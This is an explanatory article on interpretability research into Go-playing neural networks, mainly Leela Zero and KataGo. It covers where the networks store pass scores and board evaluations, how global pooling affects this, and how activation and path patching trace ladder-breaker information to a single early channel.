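Du suggests that using an edge makes sense in hindsight because players use it less often than other parts of the board. But players use the four corner points even less, and Du has no explanation for why the network didn't use those. The other edges are also active fairly often. Du suspects that some of this activity relates to the evaluation of the game but has no concrete hypothesis about what it represents.

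Part of an answer may be that a convolution can shift a whole grid more easily than it can change only the corners. Lowering a grid by one row empties 19 positions, which the padding automatically fills with zeros. No shift empties only a corner. Moving a grid diagonally by one point empties a row and a column, or 37 positions, so feature0 would lose 37 move scores. To use only the corners, the network would have to overwrite them in place, which requires filters that recognise a corner.

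According to Du, the scores move down so that first-line moves don't interfere with the information about passing. This explains why the top row has to be free of move scores, but not why the rest of the grid moves. Feature0 could have lined up with the board and left out only the top row's scores, with feature1 supplying those 19 instead of the bottom 19. Feature0 would still hold 342 scores, with 19 missing and 19 positions free. Lowering the grid may be easier to learn, because one asymmetric kernel empties the whole top row, whereas blanking that row in place takes a filter that detects the edge. Earlier versions of Leela Zero could help explain the shift by showing whether the scores moved before or after the pass weights settled on the top row. Du recommends looking at earlier checkpoints and smaller versions for a more basic reason, to see whether the results generalise.

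A reader of Du's study proposed giving a network some "off-board" space, so that it wouldn't have to squeeze the board to make room. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) had already used something similar in a network for the board game Hex. The input extends a 9 by 9 board by two rows or columns on every side, from 81 cells to 169, and fills the new cells with dummy stones, which give convolutions at the edge more meaningful input than zeros. If Leela Zero's scores moved only to make room for the pass, a Go network trained with such a margin should store each score at its own point.

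### Looking for the same displacement elsewhere

No one appears to have published a search for the same displacement in a second Go network. ELF OpenGo is the obvious candidate because its design is so close to Leela Zero's. The search should cover all four directions, because training on rotated and reflected positions doesn't favor the top edge over the others. A network that stored its pass information along the left edge and its move scores one column to the right of their points would confirm the finding just as well.

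Networks with other policy heads could show what the displacement depends on. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) tried a head that combines all channels into one grid and uses its 361 numbers directly as the move scores, with no linear layer and no pass. Nothing after this grid can undo a displacement, so the grid must line up with the board, and no row has to be cleared for a pass. Some channels could still lie off their points earlier in such a network, if a later block moves them back. KataGo's policy head does output a pass, but Wu gave it global pooling, which lets it compute the pass score without a spare row.

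Chess allows a cleaner comparison because it has no pass. Leela Chess Zero's classical policy head, described in *Neural network topology*, is a convolution followed by a fully connected layer with 1,858 outputs, so it can undo a displacement just as Leela Zero's head can. If its move channels were also displaced, passing couldn't be the only cause. Recent work on this program has concentrated on a different architecture. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version that treats each square like a word in a language model and has no convolutional grid in which scores could be stored a row off.

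The nearest parallel is in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network with three layers of 32 channels. They noticed that the activations in many channels were shifted relative to the level, and estimated each channel's offset by fitting its activations with shifted copies of facts about the level. They list nonzero offsets for 71 of the 96 channels.

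| Offset | Channels |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| One square up | 30 |
| One square left | 18 |
| One square up and one left | 21 |
| Two squares up and one left | 1 |
| One square down | 1 |

Displaced storage is therefore normal in this network, even though Sokoban has no pass. As in Leela Zero, a fully connected part at the end reads the flattened grids, so it can correct any fixed offset. Some offsets are less certain than others, because the fits are far from perfect. The predicted and actual activations correlate at about 0.66 for channels that track box movement and 0.40 for channels that Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label. They also checked all 96 offsets by eye and judged them correct.

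One kernel in the network passes the contents of one channel to another, shifted up one square. The first channel marks the squares from which a box will move down, and the second marks those from which the agent will move down. The shift matches the game, where an agent pushing a box down stands on the square above it. Both channels have an offset of zero, so each still stores its information in the right place. An off-centre kernel weight therefore does not prove that storage is displaced, and one has to know what the two channels represent to interpret it.

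There is also reason to doubt that the Sokoban offsets and Leela Zero's lowered scores have the same cause. The Sokoban network begins with two 4 by 4 convolutions, and a 4 by 4 window has no central square. Under a common padding convention, the window extends one square up and left and two squares down and right. Two such layers centre each output on the square one row down and one column to the right, so information about a square is stored one row up and one column to the left of it. All but one of the 71 displaced channels are off in one or both of these directions. This explanation is inferred from the architecture, but it accounts for a pattern that would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Leela Zero's convolutions are all 3 by 3 or 1 by 1 and have a true centre, so their shape doesn't favour a lower row.

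## Whole-board judgements stored across many points

Like the pass, the evaluation of the game belongs to no single point, and Leela Zero has no separate place to store it. The value head reads the same 256 channels as the policy head, so anything the network has computed about the result must share those channels with the stones and the move scores. The pass score comes mainly from the top row, but the evaluation is spread across the whole board. Evidence for the player to move is stored on alternate points, and evidence against that player is stored on the points in between.

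### From one grid to one number

The value head starts with a 1 by 1 convolution, like the policy head, but it makes one grid instead of two. Du calls this grid the *value board*:

V(x, y) = ReLU(a + Σ u(k) × X(k, x, y))

where k runs over the 256 channels. A fully connected layer then turns the 361 numbers of the value board into 256 *value features*:

h(j) = ReLU(c(j) + Σ A(j, x, y) × V(x, y))

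A second linear layer adds up the features, and the function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1:

v = tanh(d + Σ B(j) × h(j))

Tanh never changes a sign, so the player to move is ahead whenever the total is positive. On one of Du's example boards, White is to move and v is −0.938, so the total before tanh is about −1.72. If we read (1 + v)/2 as a probability, White has a 3% chance of winning.

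Features are never negative, so the sign of the weight B(j) determines which player feature j favours. Du reports in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* that 6 features have positive weights and 49 have negative ones. The other 201 weights are smaller than one ten-millionth, so more than three quarters of the features do nothing. The likely cause is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training unless the loss gradient counteracts it.

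As long as a group of features stays above zero, their contributions add up to one weighted sum of the value board, so 49 features that take input from the same points can have the same effect as a single feature with larger weights. The split of 6 to 49 therefore doesn't bias Leela Zero toward low evaluations. Having several features is useful mainly because their constants c(j) can differ, so that some switch on earlier than others and the evaluation can rise or fall along a curve.

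### Two interlocking sets of points

The first linear layer has a separate weight for every pairing of a feature with a point, so Du could draw each feature's weights as a picture of the board. All 55 working features show patterns that Du describes as checkerboard-like. The 6 favourable features share one pattern, and the 49 unfavourable ones have the same pattern shifted by one column. Shifting a checkerboard by one column swaps its colours, so the two sets of points interlock. If the checkerboards were exact, one set would have 181 points and the other 180.

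A 4 by 4 board with one feature of each kind shows how such a head works. The favourable feature adds up the points where x + y is even, which include the top-left corner, and the unfavourable feature adds up the rest.

| Row | Value board | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
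| Bottom | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 |

The totals are 6 for and 2 against. With weights of 0.25 and −0.25 in the second layer, v = tanh(0.25 × (6 − 2)) = tanh(1), or about 0.76. Reflecting the value board from left to right moves each of its eight ones to a point of the other colour, so the totals become 2 and 6 and v becomes −0.76. The average of the grid is 0.5 in both cases, so you can tell who is winning only from the positions of the numbers.

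The weights show where the head reads from but not what each point contributes. A point might hold a local judgement, such as who will own its corner, or a copy of a judgement about the whole board, since by layer 8 every point can depend on every stone. Replacing one quarter of the value board with values from another position could help distinguish these possibilities. The effect should depend on what happens in that quarter if the points hold local judgements, but should be similar for any quarter if they hold copies of one whole-board judgement. Du asks whether Leela Zero counts territory at the end of a game but didn't test it.

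Du also doesn't report an experiment on the evaluation like the rotated-board experiment on the pass. A simple one would be to shift the value board one column sideways just before the first linear layer. If the checkerboards matter as much as the weights suggest, this should push many confident evaluations towards the opposite sign.

### Why two sets of points

The ReLU may explain these patterns. Because of it, the value board has no negative numbers, so a point can't hold −2 to record evidence against the player to move. The network must therefore also store unfavourable evidence as positive numbers, and since there is only one grid, these have to go at different points from the favourable evidence. This explanation is an inference from the architecture. Du describes the patterns as yet to be explained.

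The arithmetic shows that separate points might be convenient but are not necessary. The constant a could put the neutral level at 1, so that 2 means good and 0 means bad. On the 4 by 4 board, the head could then compute

v = tanh(0.25 × (ΣV − 16))

wherever the numbers happen to be. The ReLU would cut off only evidence below −1, and a higher neutral level would make even that rare. The first convolution can also give some channels negative weights, so it can subtract unfavourable evidence from favourable evidence before the ReLU applies.

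Reducing interference from other channels might be a better reason. The value board mixes all 256 channels, many of which hold stones, edges or move scores. In the 4 by 4 example, adding 1 to every point raises the totals from 6 and 2 to 14 and 10, but the difference is still 4, so the evaluation doesn't change. Anything that varies slowly across the board would nearly cancel in the same way. This is also an inference, and the cancellation works only if the favourable and unfavourable weights in Leela Zero roughly balance.

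Neither argument explains why the points alternate. Leela Zero trains on randomly rotated and reflected positions, and if favourable evidence were stored on the left half of the board and unfavourable evidence on the right, a left-right reflection would swap the two. A checkerboard on a 19 by 19 board keeps its colours under every rotation and reflection because 19 is odd. For example, a left-right reflection sends x to 18 − x, which doesn't change whether x + y is even or odd. The 4 by 4 board has an even width, which is why reflecting it reversed the evaluation. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because alternating square rings around the centre would also be unchanged by every rotation and reflection.

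A network can tell the two colours apart by working inward from the border. Start with a channel of zeros and repeatedly apply

g(x, y) ← ReLU(1 − g(x − 1, y))

with zero padding. The first step gives ones everywhere. The second gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 from the left edge, the third gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the fourth gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Each step extends the stripes by one column, so 19 steps cover the board, and Leela Zero's blocks contain 80 convolutions. If r holds the same kind of stripes running along the rows, ReLU(g − r) + ReLU(r − g) is a checkerboard. This proves only that a convolutional network can make one. Nobody has traced how Leela Zero does it.

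If the checkerboards arise because the value head has only one non-negative grid, a network with several grids there should have weaker checkerboards or none, because it can put the two kinds of evidence in different grids. Leela Chess Zero has 32 grids in its value head, but its 8 by 8 board has an even width, which also removes the symmetry. Comparing two Go networks that differ only in the number of grids would be a cleaner test.

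### Checkerboards without strides

Checkerboard patterns are a familiar defect in images generated by neural networks. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced them largely to *deconvolution* in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. This operation enlarges an image by adding a square of output for every input pixel. If the squares are three pixels wide but start two pixels apart, they overlap along every second row and column, and some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The pattern appeared in their image generators even before training.

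A network that never generates images can have the same problem during training. A *strided* convolution moves its window by two or more points at a time, and computing its gradients involves a deconvolution. Some inputs then receive several times the gradient of their neighbours for no good reason.

That can't be what happens in Leela Zero, because all its convolutions move one point at a time, so every interior point lies under exactly nine positions of a 3 by 3 window. Pooling layers can also cause high-frequency patterns, but Leela Zero has none. As far as Du knows, nobody had previously observed checkerboards in a convolutional network without strides or pooling.

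Odena and colleagues also found that networks often learn milder checkerboards when the squares overlap evenly. This is only a loose precedent for Leela Zero, whose convolutions use the same weights at every point. A deconvolution with a stride of two uses different weights for neighbouring output pixels, even when the squares overlap evenly, so it can easily learn an alternating pattern.

The first linear layer also uses the patterns in the value head, so they are not just an artifact. That layer starts with no preference for any arrangement of the points, so its checkerboards must come from training. Perhaps the residual stream had a faint checkerboard early on and the head learned to use it, or the two developed together. Earlier versions of Leela Zero could show which of these happened.

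### Wu's sixteen pooled channels

With global pooling, a network can judge the whole board without assigning the judgement to particular points. Before KataGo, Wu trained networks to predict the moves of strong human players, and in December 2017 he added a side branch to the policy head. The branch computed 16 channels and took the maximum, average and standard deviation of each over the whole board. A matrix then turned these 48 numbers into adjustments that the network applied equally at every point.

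Wu looked at the 16 channels just before the pooling and could recognise most of them.

| What the channels respond to | Number |
|---|---|
| The stage of the game, from nearby stones, settled groups and unfinished borders | 4 |
| The last move or the one before it | 5 |
| A ko fight worth something | 1 |
| Urgent areas and weak groups | 4 |
| Areas that the player to move controls | 1 |
| Areas that the opponent controls | 1 |

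The ko channel visibly affected play. After a player captured an important ko, the network suggested threats all over the board, including some too far from the ko for convolutions to connect the two easily. It no longer suggested these threats when there was no ko.

The two territory channels bear most directly on the evaluation. Suppose p is 1 at every point that the player to move controls and 0 elsewhere, and q does the same for the opponent. Then

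lead = 361 × (average of p − average of q)

If one player owns 184 points and the other 177, the averages are about 0.510 and 0.490, and the lead is 7. The network can store each point's owner at that point and use pooling to add up the totals. The real channels are rougher, but they appeared in a network that had never trained on results or scores. One of Wu's later networks had a territory channel that correctly treated a white group as dead while it was still on the board. Wu supposes that knowing who is ahead helps predict whether a player will choose a risky or a safe move.

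An expert assigned the labels by looking at pictures, and Wu could not explain why the network needed five channels for the last moves. The picture of the ko channel also shows odd checker-like patterns across the board away from the ko, and Wu suggests that they reflect the shapes the channel responds to. Wu's work came more than five years before Du's study, although the network did have global pooling.

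### What pooling is worth

When Wu removed the pooling from a larger network of about 3 million parameters, the loss rose by about 0.04 *nats* early in training. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, so this rise means the network gave the moves humans played about 4% less probability on average. Wu expected the gap to shrink to perhaps 0.01 nats by the end. Pooling helped more inside the network, where adding it to two of the 12 residual blocks lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, a gain that remained after about 60 million training steps. Wu's explanation is that pooling in the head can only raise or lower the scores of moves the network has already identified, whereas pooling in the blocks can change how later layers process the position.

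Wu also compared playing strength on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The ratings are comparable only within a row.

| Networks | With pooling | Without pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's early networks, 100 search steps per move | 160 | 107 and 88 |
| Wu's early networks, 400 search steps per move | 527 | 450 and 447 |
| KataGo, after about two days of training | 1329 | 1153 |

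Luck in training could account for the early comparison's gains of 53 and 72 points at 100 search steps. The comparison has one network with pooling and two without, and elsewhere Wu found a gap of 74 points between two networks with identical designs and training methods. The KataGo result is more convincing. Its gap of 176 points corresponds to winning about 73% of games, and Wu estimates that the version without pooling needed 1.6 times as much training to reach the same level, but the result compares only one run of each version.

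In *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*, Cazenave tested a more local kind of pooling in a network that only evaluates positions. The standard version had a head much like Leela Zero's, with one 19 by 19 grid feeding two fully connected layers. The new version averaged 2 by 2 windows at two stages, shrinking the grids to 10 by 10 and then 6 by 6, and won 70% of 200 games. The two versions ended training with almost the same loss, so much of the new one's success was probably due to its speed. It was a third of the size, and each player had only half a second per move.

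Cazenave argues that averaging encourages a network to represent the probable owner of each area, because the average of those probabilities is closely related to the result. He didn't examine the grids to check. Averaging would also interfere with a checkerboard like Leela Zero's, because every full 2 by 2 window contains two points of each colour, so its average doesn't show which colour held the evidence.

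### How KataGo scores the pass and the result

KataGo's pooling layers compute three numbers for each channel: its average, its maximum, and its average multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the board's width. KataGo plays on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, and the third number lets one set of weights adjust to the board's size. In the largest network of the original run, three of the 20 blocks pool 64 channels and use the results to adjust the other 192.

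The policy head pools 48 channels in the same way, which gives 144 numbers. A linear layer computes the pass logit directly from them:

logit(pass) = b0 + Σ w(i) × p(i)

where p(i) are the pooled numbers and b0 is a constant, if the layer has one. Wu gives the reason in a few words: the pass "is not associated with any board location". The scores for ordinary moves come from a 1 by 1 convolution with no fully connected layer after it, so they must line up with the board by the end.

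The value head also pools 48 channels. It replaces the maximum with a third version of the average, scaled by ((b − 14)² − 10)/100, because the possible difference in score grows with the area of the board. Two fully connected layers then turn the pooled numbers into the chances of a win and a loss, an expected score and several other estimates. Rearranging the points at the input to this head, with each point's channel values kept together, would not change these outputs. So a value's position alone can't determine whether it counts for or against a player. In the 4 by 4 example, a head that pools one channel would give the original board and its reflection the same evaluation.

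KataGo's training also directly rewards storing information about territory at the points concerned. The same 48 channels feed another 1 by 1 convolution, which predicts the final owner of every point, from +1 for the player to move to −1 for the opponent. Leela Zero's value head is trained on a single result per game, with no information about which part of the board decided it. Because KataGo makes a prediction for every point, a mistake about one corner produces a large correction in that corner. Without its ownership and score targets, KataGo reached 1139 Elo instead of 1329, so these targets added about as much strength as the pooling.

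### Whether pooling makes the edges unnecessary

Pooling removes the most obvious reason to clear a row for the pass, but the edges could still be useful. Only three of KataGo's 20 blocks pool, so the network may need somewhere to keep whole-board information between them. Pooling the maximum could even make an edge more useful, since one high number in a quiet corner can send a signal to every point.

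No published experiment appears to have tested this. KataGo's run without pooling is not a proper test, because Wu removed pooling only from the blocks and the scores for ordinary moves, so the pass logit still came from pooled numbers. The run also measured playing strength, not where the network stored information. A proper test would involve training two copies of Leela Zero's design, one with pooling in its blocks and pass output and one without, and then looking for displaced move scores and busy edges in both.

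The closest evidence comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) showed that large models use about 2% of the patches, mostly in plain background, to store information about the whole image. A linear classifier could recover the position of 22.8% of these patches, compared with 41.7% of ordinary ones, but one such patch was enough to identify types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch. The effect disappeared when the models had a few extra vectors that belonged to no patch. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced part of the cause to patches taking in information from the vector that summarises the image. Blocking this reduced the average size of the unusual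 patch vectors by 76.3%. The patches used for storage change from image to image, whereas Leela Zero always uses the top row, but the effect of the extra vectors makes it more plausible that a Go network with somewhere else to store whole-board information would not store it at the edges.

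## Ladder outcomes recorded in one early channel

The attacker's next move in a ladder is at a single point, so it has an obvious place in the grids, but its value depends on whether a ladder breaker is on the path ahead. A convolutional network has to combine these two pieces of information before it can score the move correctly.

Go networks are slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) tracked a network's play in 100 ladder positions through training. Its ladder play improved, got worse after each cut in the learning rate and then recovered, but it was still making mistakes late in the run. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps per move reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. The paper suggests that convolutional networks may be poorly suited to ladders and may memorise specific situations instead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman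 Go AIs* (2022) reports that a ladder input solved the problem in KataGo, but Leela Zero has no such input.

The forum user xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven versions of Leela Zero on ladders that cross most of the board. When the ladder worked, the policy gave the correct first move a probability of 28% in an early 5-block version, 50 to 54% in the next three, 88% with 15 blocks, 78% with 20 and 97% with 40. When a breaker spoiled the ladder, the 10-, 15- and 20-block versions had a blind spot even with 2,000 search steps, while the 40-block version chose correctly without reading the ladder out. xela guessed that 20 blocks were too few to take in the whole board. By the reach formula, however, six blocks are enough to cover the 12 points between the breaker and the ladder move, which counts against this guess. The larger network's capacity or its longer training is a more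 likely cause.

Even the later networks could misplay ladders badly. In the same thread, the user ez4u let version 266 start a working ladder and then placed a breaker on its path. The network's top-rated reply left the breaker in place, and only three of 1.3 million search steps explored the escape that refutes that reply. The policy guides the search, so a move that the policy rates too low may hardly be examined.

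### Fifty pairs of boards

To find out how Leela Zero makes this judgement in a single pass, Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair have the same start of a ladder, but only one has a breaker. Black is always the attacker and moves next. The ladder's position, its starting length and the breaker's position vary from pair to pair.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* measures the log probability that the policy head gives to the move that continues the ladder. The mean is −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. In a typical pair of positions, the breaker makes the move about 12 times less likely.

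Du used only two starting lengths because Leela Zero was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. Longer ladders have less distance left to run, but Du attributes their difficulty to their rarity in the training data, since players almost never play ladders out in real games. This slightly supports the suspicion about memorising in the ELF OpenGo paper, because a general procedure for following a diagonal should work equally well however many stones are already on it.

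Uberdude had suggested a stricter test in the forum thread, because a network might have learned only that a stone in the far corner is bad for the attacker. The test moves the stone sideways, one point at a time, until it no longer breaks the ladder, and checks whether the network's judgement changes when the ladder starts to work. Du's varied positions make it less likely that the network just memorised a corner, but Du doesn't report positions where the stone narrowly fails to break the ladder.

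### Activation patching and path patching

*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. Du runs the board with the breaker and saves its activations, then runs the board without the breaker and overwrites the chosen activations with the saved ones. The rest of the pass continues as usual, so every later layer works from the altered numbers. The effect of the patch is

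effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is a log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it lowered the move as much as a real breaker does. For an effect of 79.9%, the patched log probability is

−0.925 + 0.799 × (−3.375 + 0.925) ≈ −2.88

which is a probability of about 5.6%. The patch takes the move from about 40% to about 6%, although there is still no breaker on the board.

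Patching a layer changes everything downstream of it, so the result combines the layer's direct contribution to the output with its influence on later layers. *Path patching* separates them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a residual network with two layers, f0 and f1. Its output can be written with a separate copy of the input for each route through the network:

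output = x0 + f0(x1) + f1(x2 + f0(x3))

Normally all four copies are equal. Path patching changes only the copies on the chosen routes.

Suppose that f0(x) = 2x, f1(z) = −3z, and the output is x + f0(x) + f1(x + f0(x)), where x is 0 without a breaker and 1 with one. The output is 0 without a breaker and 1 + 2 − 9 = −6 with one. Patching f0 everywhere changes both its direct contribution to the output and the input to f1, giving 2 − 6 = −4, an effect of 67%. Patching only its direct route gives +2, an effect of −33%. So a layer can push the output one way directly and the other way through a later layer.

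There are eight routes through three layers and about a trillion through 40, so nobody tests them all. A common procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, isolates the link between two components. The researcher changes the first component, freezes the components in between at their original values and saves what arrives at the second. In a final run, the researcher changes only the second component, setting it to the saved value. Du could apply this to Leela Zero after rewriting each block as an exact addition to the residual stream.

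### Channel 118 in the first five layers

Du first patched each of the 256 channels through all 40 layers. The effect was below 0.1% for 13 channels and between 0.1% and 1% for another 91. Du concludes that much of the network plays no part in judging these ladders, though the other 152 channels had larger effects.

Path patching, which gave clearer results, showed that layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect on the ladder move's score. The direct effects mostly grow towards the end of the network, though a few late layers have the opposite effect, perhaps to keep the network from becoming overconfident. But when Du included the indirect routes, the first five or so layers had a very large effect, because they compute something that later layers use.

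Most of the information about the ladder's outcome is in one channel. Patching channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 has an effect of 79.9%, though it changes only 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers, one in 256 of the activations in those layers. The next largest effect from patching a single channel this way is 15.7%, for channel 244.

| Source of breaker information | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
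| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0 to 4 | 15.7% | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0 to 4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| The whole board | 100% | 3.4% |

The last column gives each effect as a probability, calculated with the formula above. Channel 118 accounts for 79.9% of the drop when measured on a log scale, but 94% when measured on a probability scale.

When Du changed channel 118, the move score changed too, which is strong evidence that the channel carries the breaker information. Activations alone would have suggested other channels, some of which looked like the ladder being played out across the board, but Du found that these had no causal role in the judgement.

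The experiment tests whether channel 118 is sufficient to make the network avoid the ladder, not whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the patch determines which of the two is tested. Moving breaker activations into a board without a breaker shows that the channel is nearly sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary would mean patching in the opposite direction, by putting the channel's no-breaker values into a board that has a breaker. If the move score stayed low, the network would have to be getting the information from somewhere else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a reason to expect this sometimes: a network may represent the same fact in several places, or have backup components that become active only when the usual one changes.

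It is also tempting to add the effects of channels 118 and 244 and conclude that together they explain 95.6%. Suppose a and b are 0 or 1 according to whether each channel has been patched, and

effect = 79.9a + 15.7b + c × a × b

Patching one channel at a time always leaves a or b at zero, so it can't measure c. If both channels carry the same information, c could be −15.7 and channel 244 would add nothing. If later layers need both signals, c could be positive. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this problem in language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched two sites together as when they patched one at a time. The interaction may still be small. In the one circuit where they measured it directly, changing the first component altered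 the second one's effect by a median of only 2.62%. For Leela Zero, a single joint patch of channels 118 and 244 would measure c.

### As early as the reach allows

The signal in channel 118 appears about as early as possible. On Du's example board, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and by layer 4 the channel's activations differ drastically with and without the breaker. An activation at that layer can depend on stones up to 11 points away.

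The same limit restricts where the channel's values can differ between the two boards. At layer 0, they can differ only in the 7 by 7 area around the breaker. By layer 4, this area extends 11 points from the breaker in every direction and covers much of the board, usually including the ladder.

Du patched all 361 points of the channel together, so the result identifies the channel but not the point. The relevant values could be at the ladder move's own point, one row below it like the scores in channel 24, or farther down the diagonal. Patching a single point at a time in all five layers would locate them. That would take 361 runs per pair, or 18,050 for the whole dataset, which is a modest amount of computation for a network of this size.

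In principle, the network could combine the information about the ladder and the breaker sooner, at a point between them. If they are 11 points apart, a point halfway is at most six points from each, within layer 2's reach of seven. The result would still have to travel to the ladder move's own point, which at this distance could hold the answer no earlier than layer 4.

Du wanted to learn whether Leela Zero searches inside the network, playing out future moves in successive layers. The early timing suggests it doesn't do this for ladders. A ladder needs four moves, two by each side, to advance one point diagonally, so one that runs for 11 points takes 44 moves. The network has used only 11 convolutions by the end of layer 4. It would have to simulate four moves per convolution, which is hard to believe when it could just check the diagonal for a stone. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads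 ladders with simple heuristics.

### A breaker signal that doesn't need a ladder

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same.

Judging by the test with the moved stone, the channel seems to hold something like "a defender's stone lies down this diagonal", whether or not anyone is about to start a ladder there. This is narrower than Du's description, which is that the network "pretty much records its judgement of the ladder" in this channel. Every board in the dataset already contains a ladder, so supplying this one missing fact is enough to change the move score. A later layer has to combine it with the local shape of the stones, and Du didn't investigate how Leela Zero recognises that shape.

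A convolution can produce this kind of signal easily. The ladders in the dataset run from the upper right to the lower left, so information about the breaker has to travel the other way. Take a channel that starts with a 1 at every defender's stone, and apply

g(x, y) ← max(g(x, y), g(x − 1, y + 1))

The number at each point then becomes 1 if it or its lower-left neighbour was 1. A convolution and a ReLU can compute the maximum of two non-negative numbers a and b as a + ReLU(b − a), with the residual connection supplying a. Each repetition extends a streak of ones from the stone by one point up and to the right. A 1 at the start of the ladder would indicate a stone somewhere down the diagonal. The streak would form whether or not there was a ladder. This is only an illustration, since a real ladder covers more than one diagonal and an attacker's stone in front of the breaker can change the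 outcome.

The drastic divergence by layer 4 and the smaller effects of patching other channels make it more likely that channel 118 holds a processed signal, rather than just a map of the defender's stones. Patching such a map could also change how the network reads the ladder, because it would insert the breaker and later layers could work out the ladder from it. But Leela Zero has other channels that hold the stones, and in layers 0 to 4 none of those had an effect above 15.7%. If later layers relied mainly on these maps, patching one should have a larger effect, unless they draw on several maps together. The sideways test that Uberdude proposed would help distinguish the two possibilities, because a breaker signal near the ladder should disappear when the stone leaves the path, while a map would still show the stone at its new position.

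All of this applies to one direction. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the ladder experiments with Du, found that each of the other three directions appears to have a similar breaker channel, also early and with a large effect.

### The many inputs to channel 118

The path from the breaker to channel 118 is much more spread out. Du used path patching repeatedly, working backwards from the channel, to find which channels in which layers help to form it. The search produced 154 layer-channel pairs:

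| Layer | Channels that feed channel 118 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 |

The 154 layer-channel pairs include only 89 different channels, because some channels appear in more than one layer. When only these pairs carry the breaker information, the effect on the ladder move is 31.5%, about 40% of the effect of channel 118 with all its inputs. The probability of the move falls to about 18%, compared with 5.6% for the full patch. The remaining 60% of the effect must come through connections that the search left out.

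Partial accounts of this kind are common. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a repeated phrase. Their first version explained 28.2% of the behaviour, and adding more routes raised this to 48.6%. Their score is stricter than Du's because it counts the size of the error on every example. Du's score compares signed changes in log probability, so if the patch changes the log probability too much on one board and too little on another, the errors can cancel in the average.

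Tracing the whole computation from the input to the ladder move would be much harder. Leela Zero has 40 × 256 = 10,240 layer-channel pairs, while the largest such circuit that researchers had mapped at the time was selected from only 156 components in GPT-2 small. Du judged a full map impractical and probably not very informative. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, this kind of work identifies which parts matter for a behaviour on a chosen dataset but does not show what those parts compute. Even a complete list of the inputs to channel 118 would therefore not explain how they turn a stone into a signal about a ladder.

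### Networks trained to label ladders

In *GoNN*, Wu, writing as lightvector, trained networks directly to mark every group caught in a ladder. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders extending about ten points. This agrees well with Leela Zero, where four blocks reach nine points and five reach eleven. Near the limit of this range, Wu's networks gave a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70%, instead of more than 95%. They were particularly unreliable with stones near the edge of the ladder's diagonal path, which is six points wide.

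To go beyond the reach of the convolutions, Wu designed a special block. It slides each row of the board one point farther than the row above, so that diagonals become columns:

| Original row | Row after sliding |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 0 0 0 |
| 5 6 7 8 | 0 5 6 7 8 0 0 |
| 9 a b c | 0 0 9 a b c 0 |
| d e f g | 0 0 0 d e f g |

The diagonal 4, 7, a, d is now a single column. The block computes a value v and a weight w at each point and takes a running average down each column:

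m(j) = Σ w(i) × v(i) / Σ w(i)

where both sums run over the points i up to j. It does the same in the reverse direction and with the board slid the other way, which covers all four diagonal directions, then slides the rows back and adds the results to the residual stream. If empty points have weights near zero, information can cross the whole board in one step.

The first stone in a ladder's path usually matters most, but a plain average would weight near and distant stones equally. Wu therefore transformed the weights to make recent points dominate. Suppose the average moves towards the ladder, counting attackers' stones as +1 and defenders' as −1. It stays the same at empty points, and at each stone it becomes 10% of its old value plus 90% of the stone's. An attacker's stone changes it from 0 to 0.9, and a defender's stone closer to the ladder then changes it to 0.09 − 0.9 = −0.81. This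 negative value is a clear sign that the first stone in the ladder's path is a breaker.

With this block, a network trained to label ladders was fairly accurate well beyond the range of its convolutions. But when Wu put the block into a network that predicted the moves of strong human players, the network didn't learn ladders. The loss fell by about 0.01 nats, so the network used the block for something, but Wu couldn't tell what. Training one network of four or five blocks on moves and ladder labels together also mostly failed. That network learned local captures well but not long ladders, unless Wu gave so much weight to the labels that move prediction suffered.

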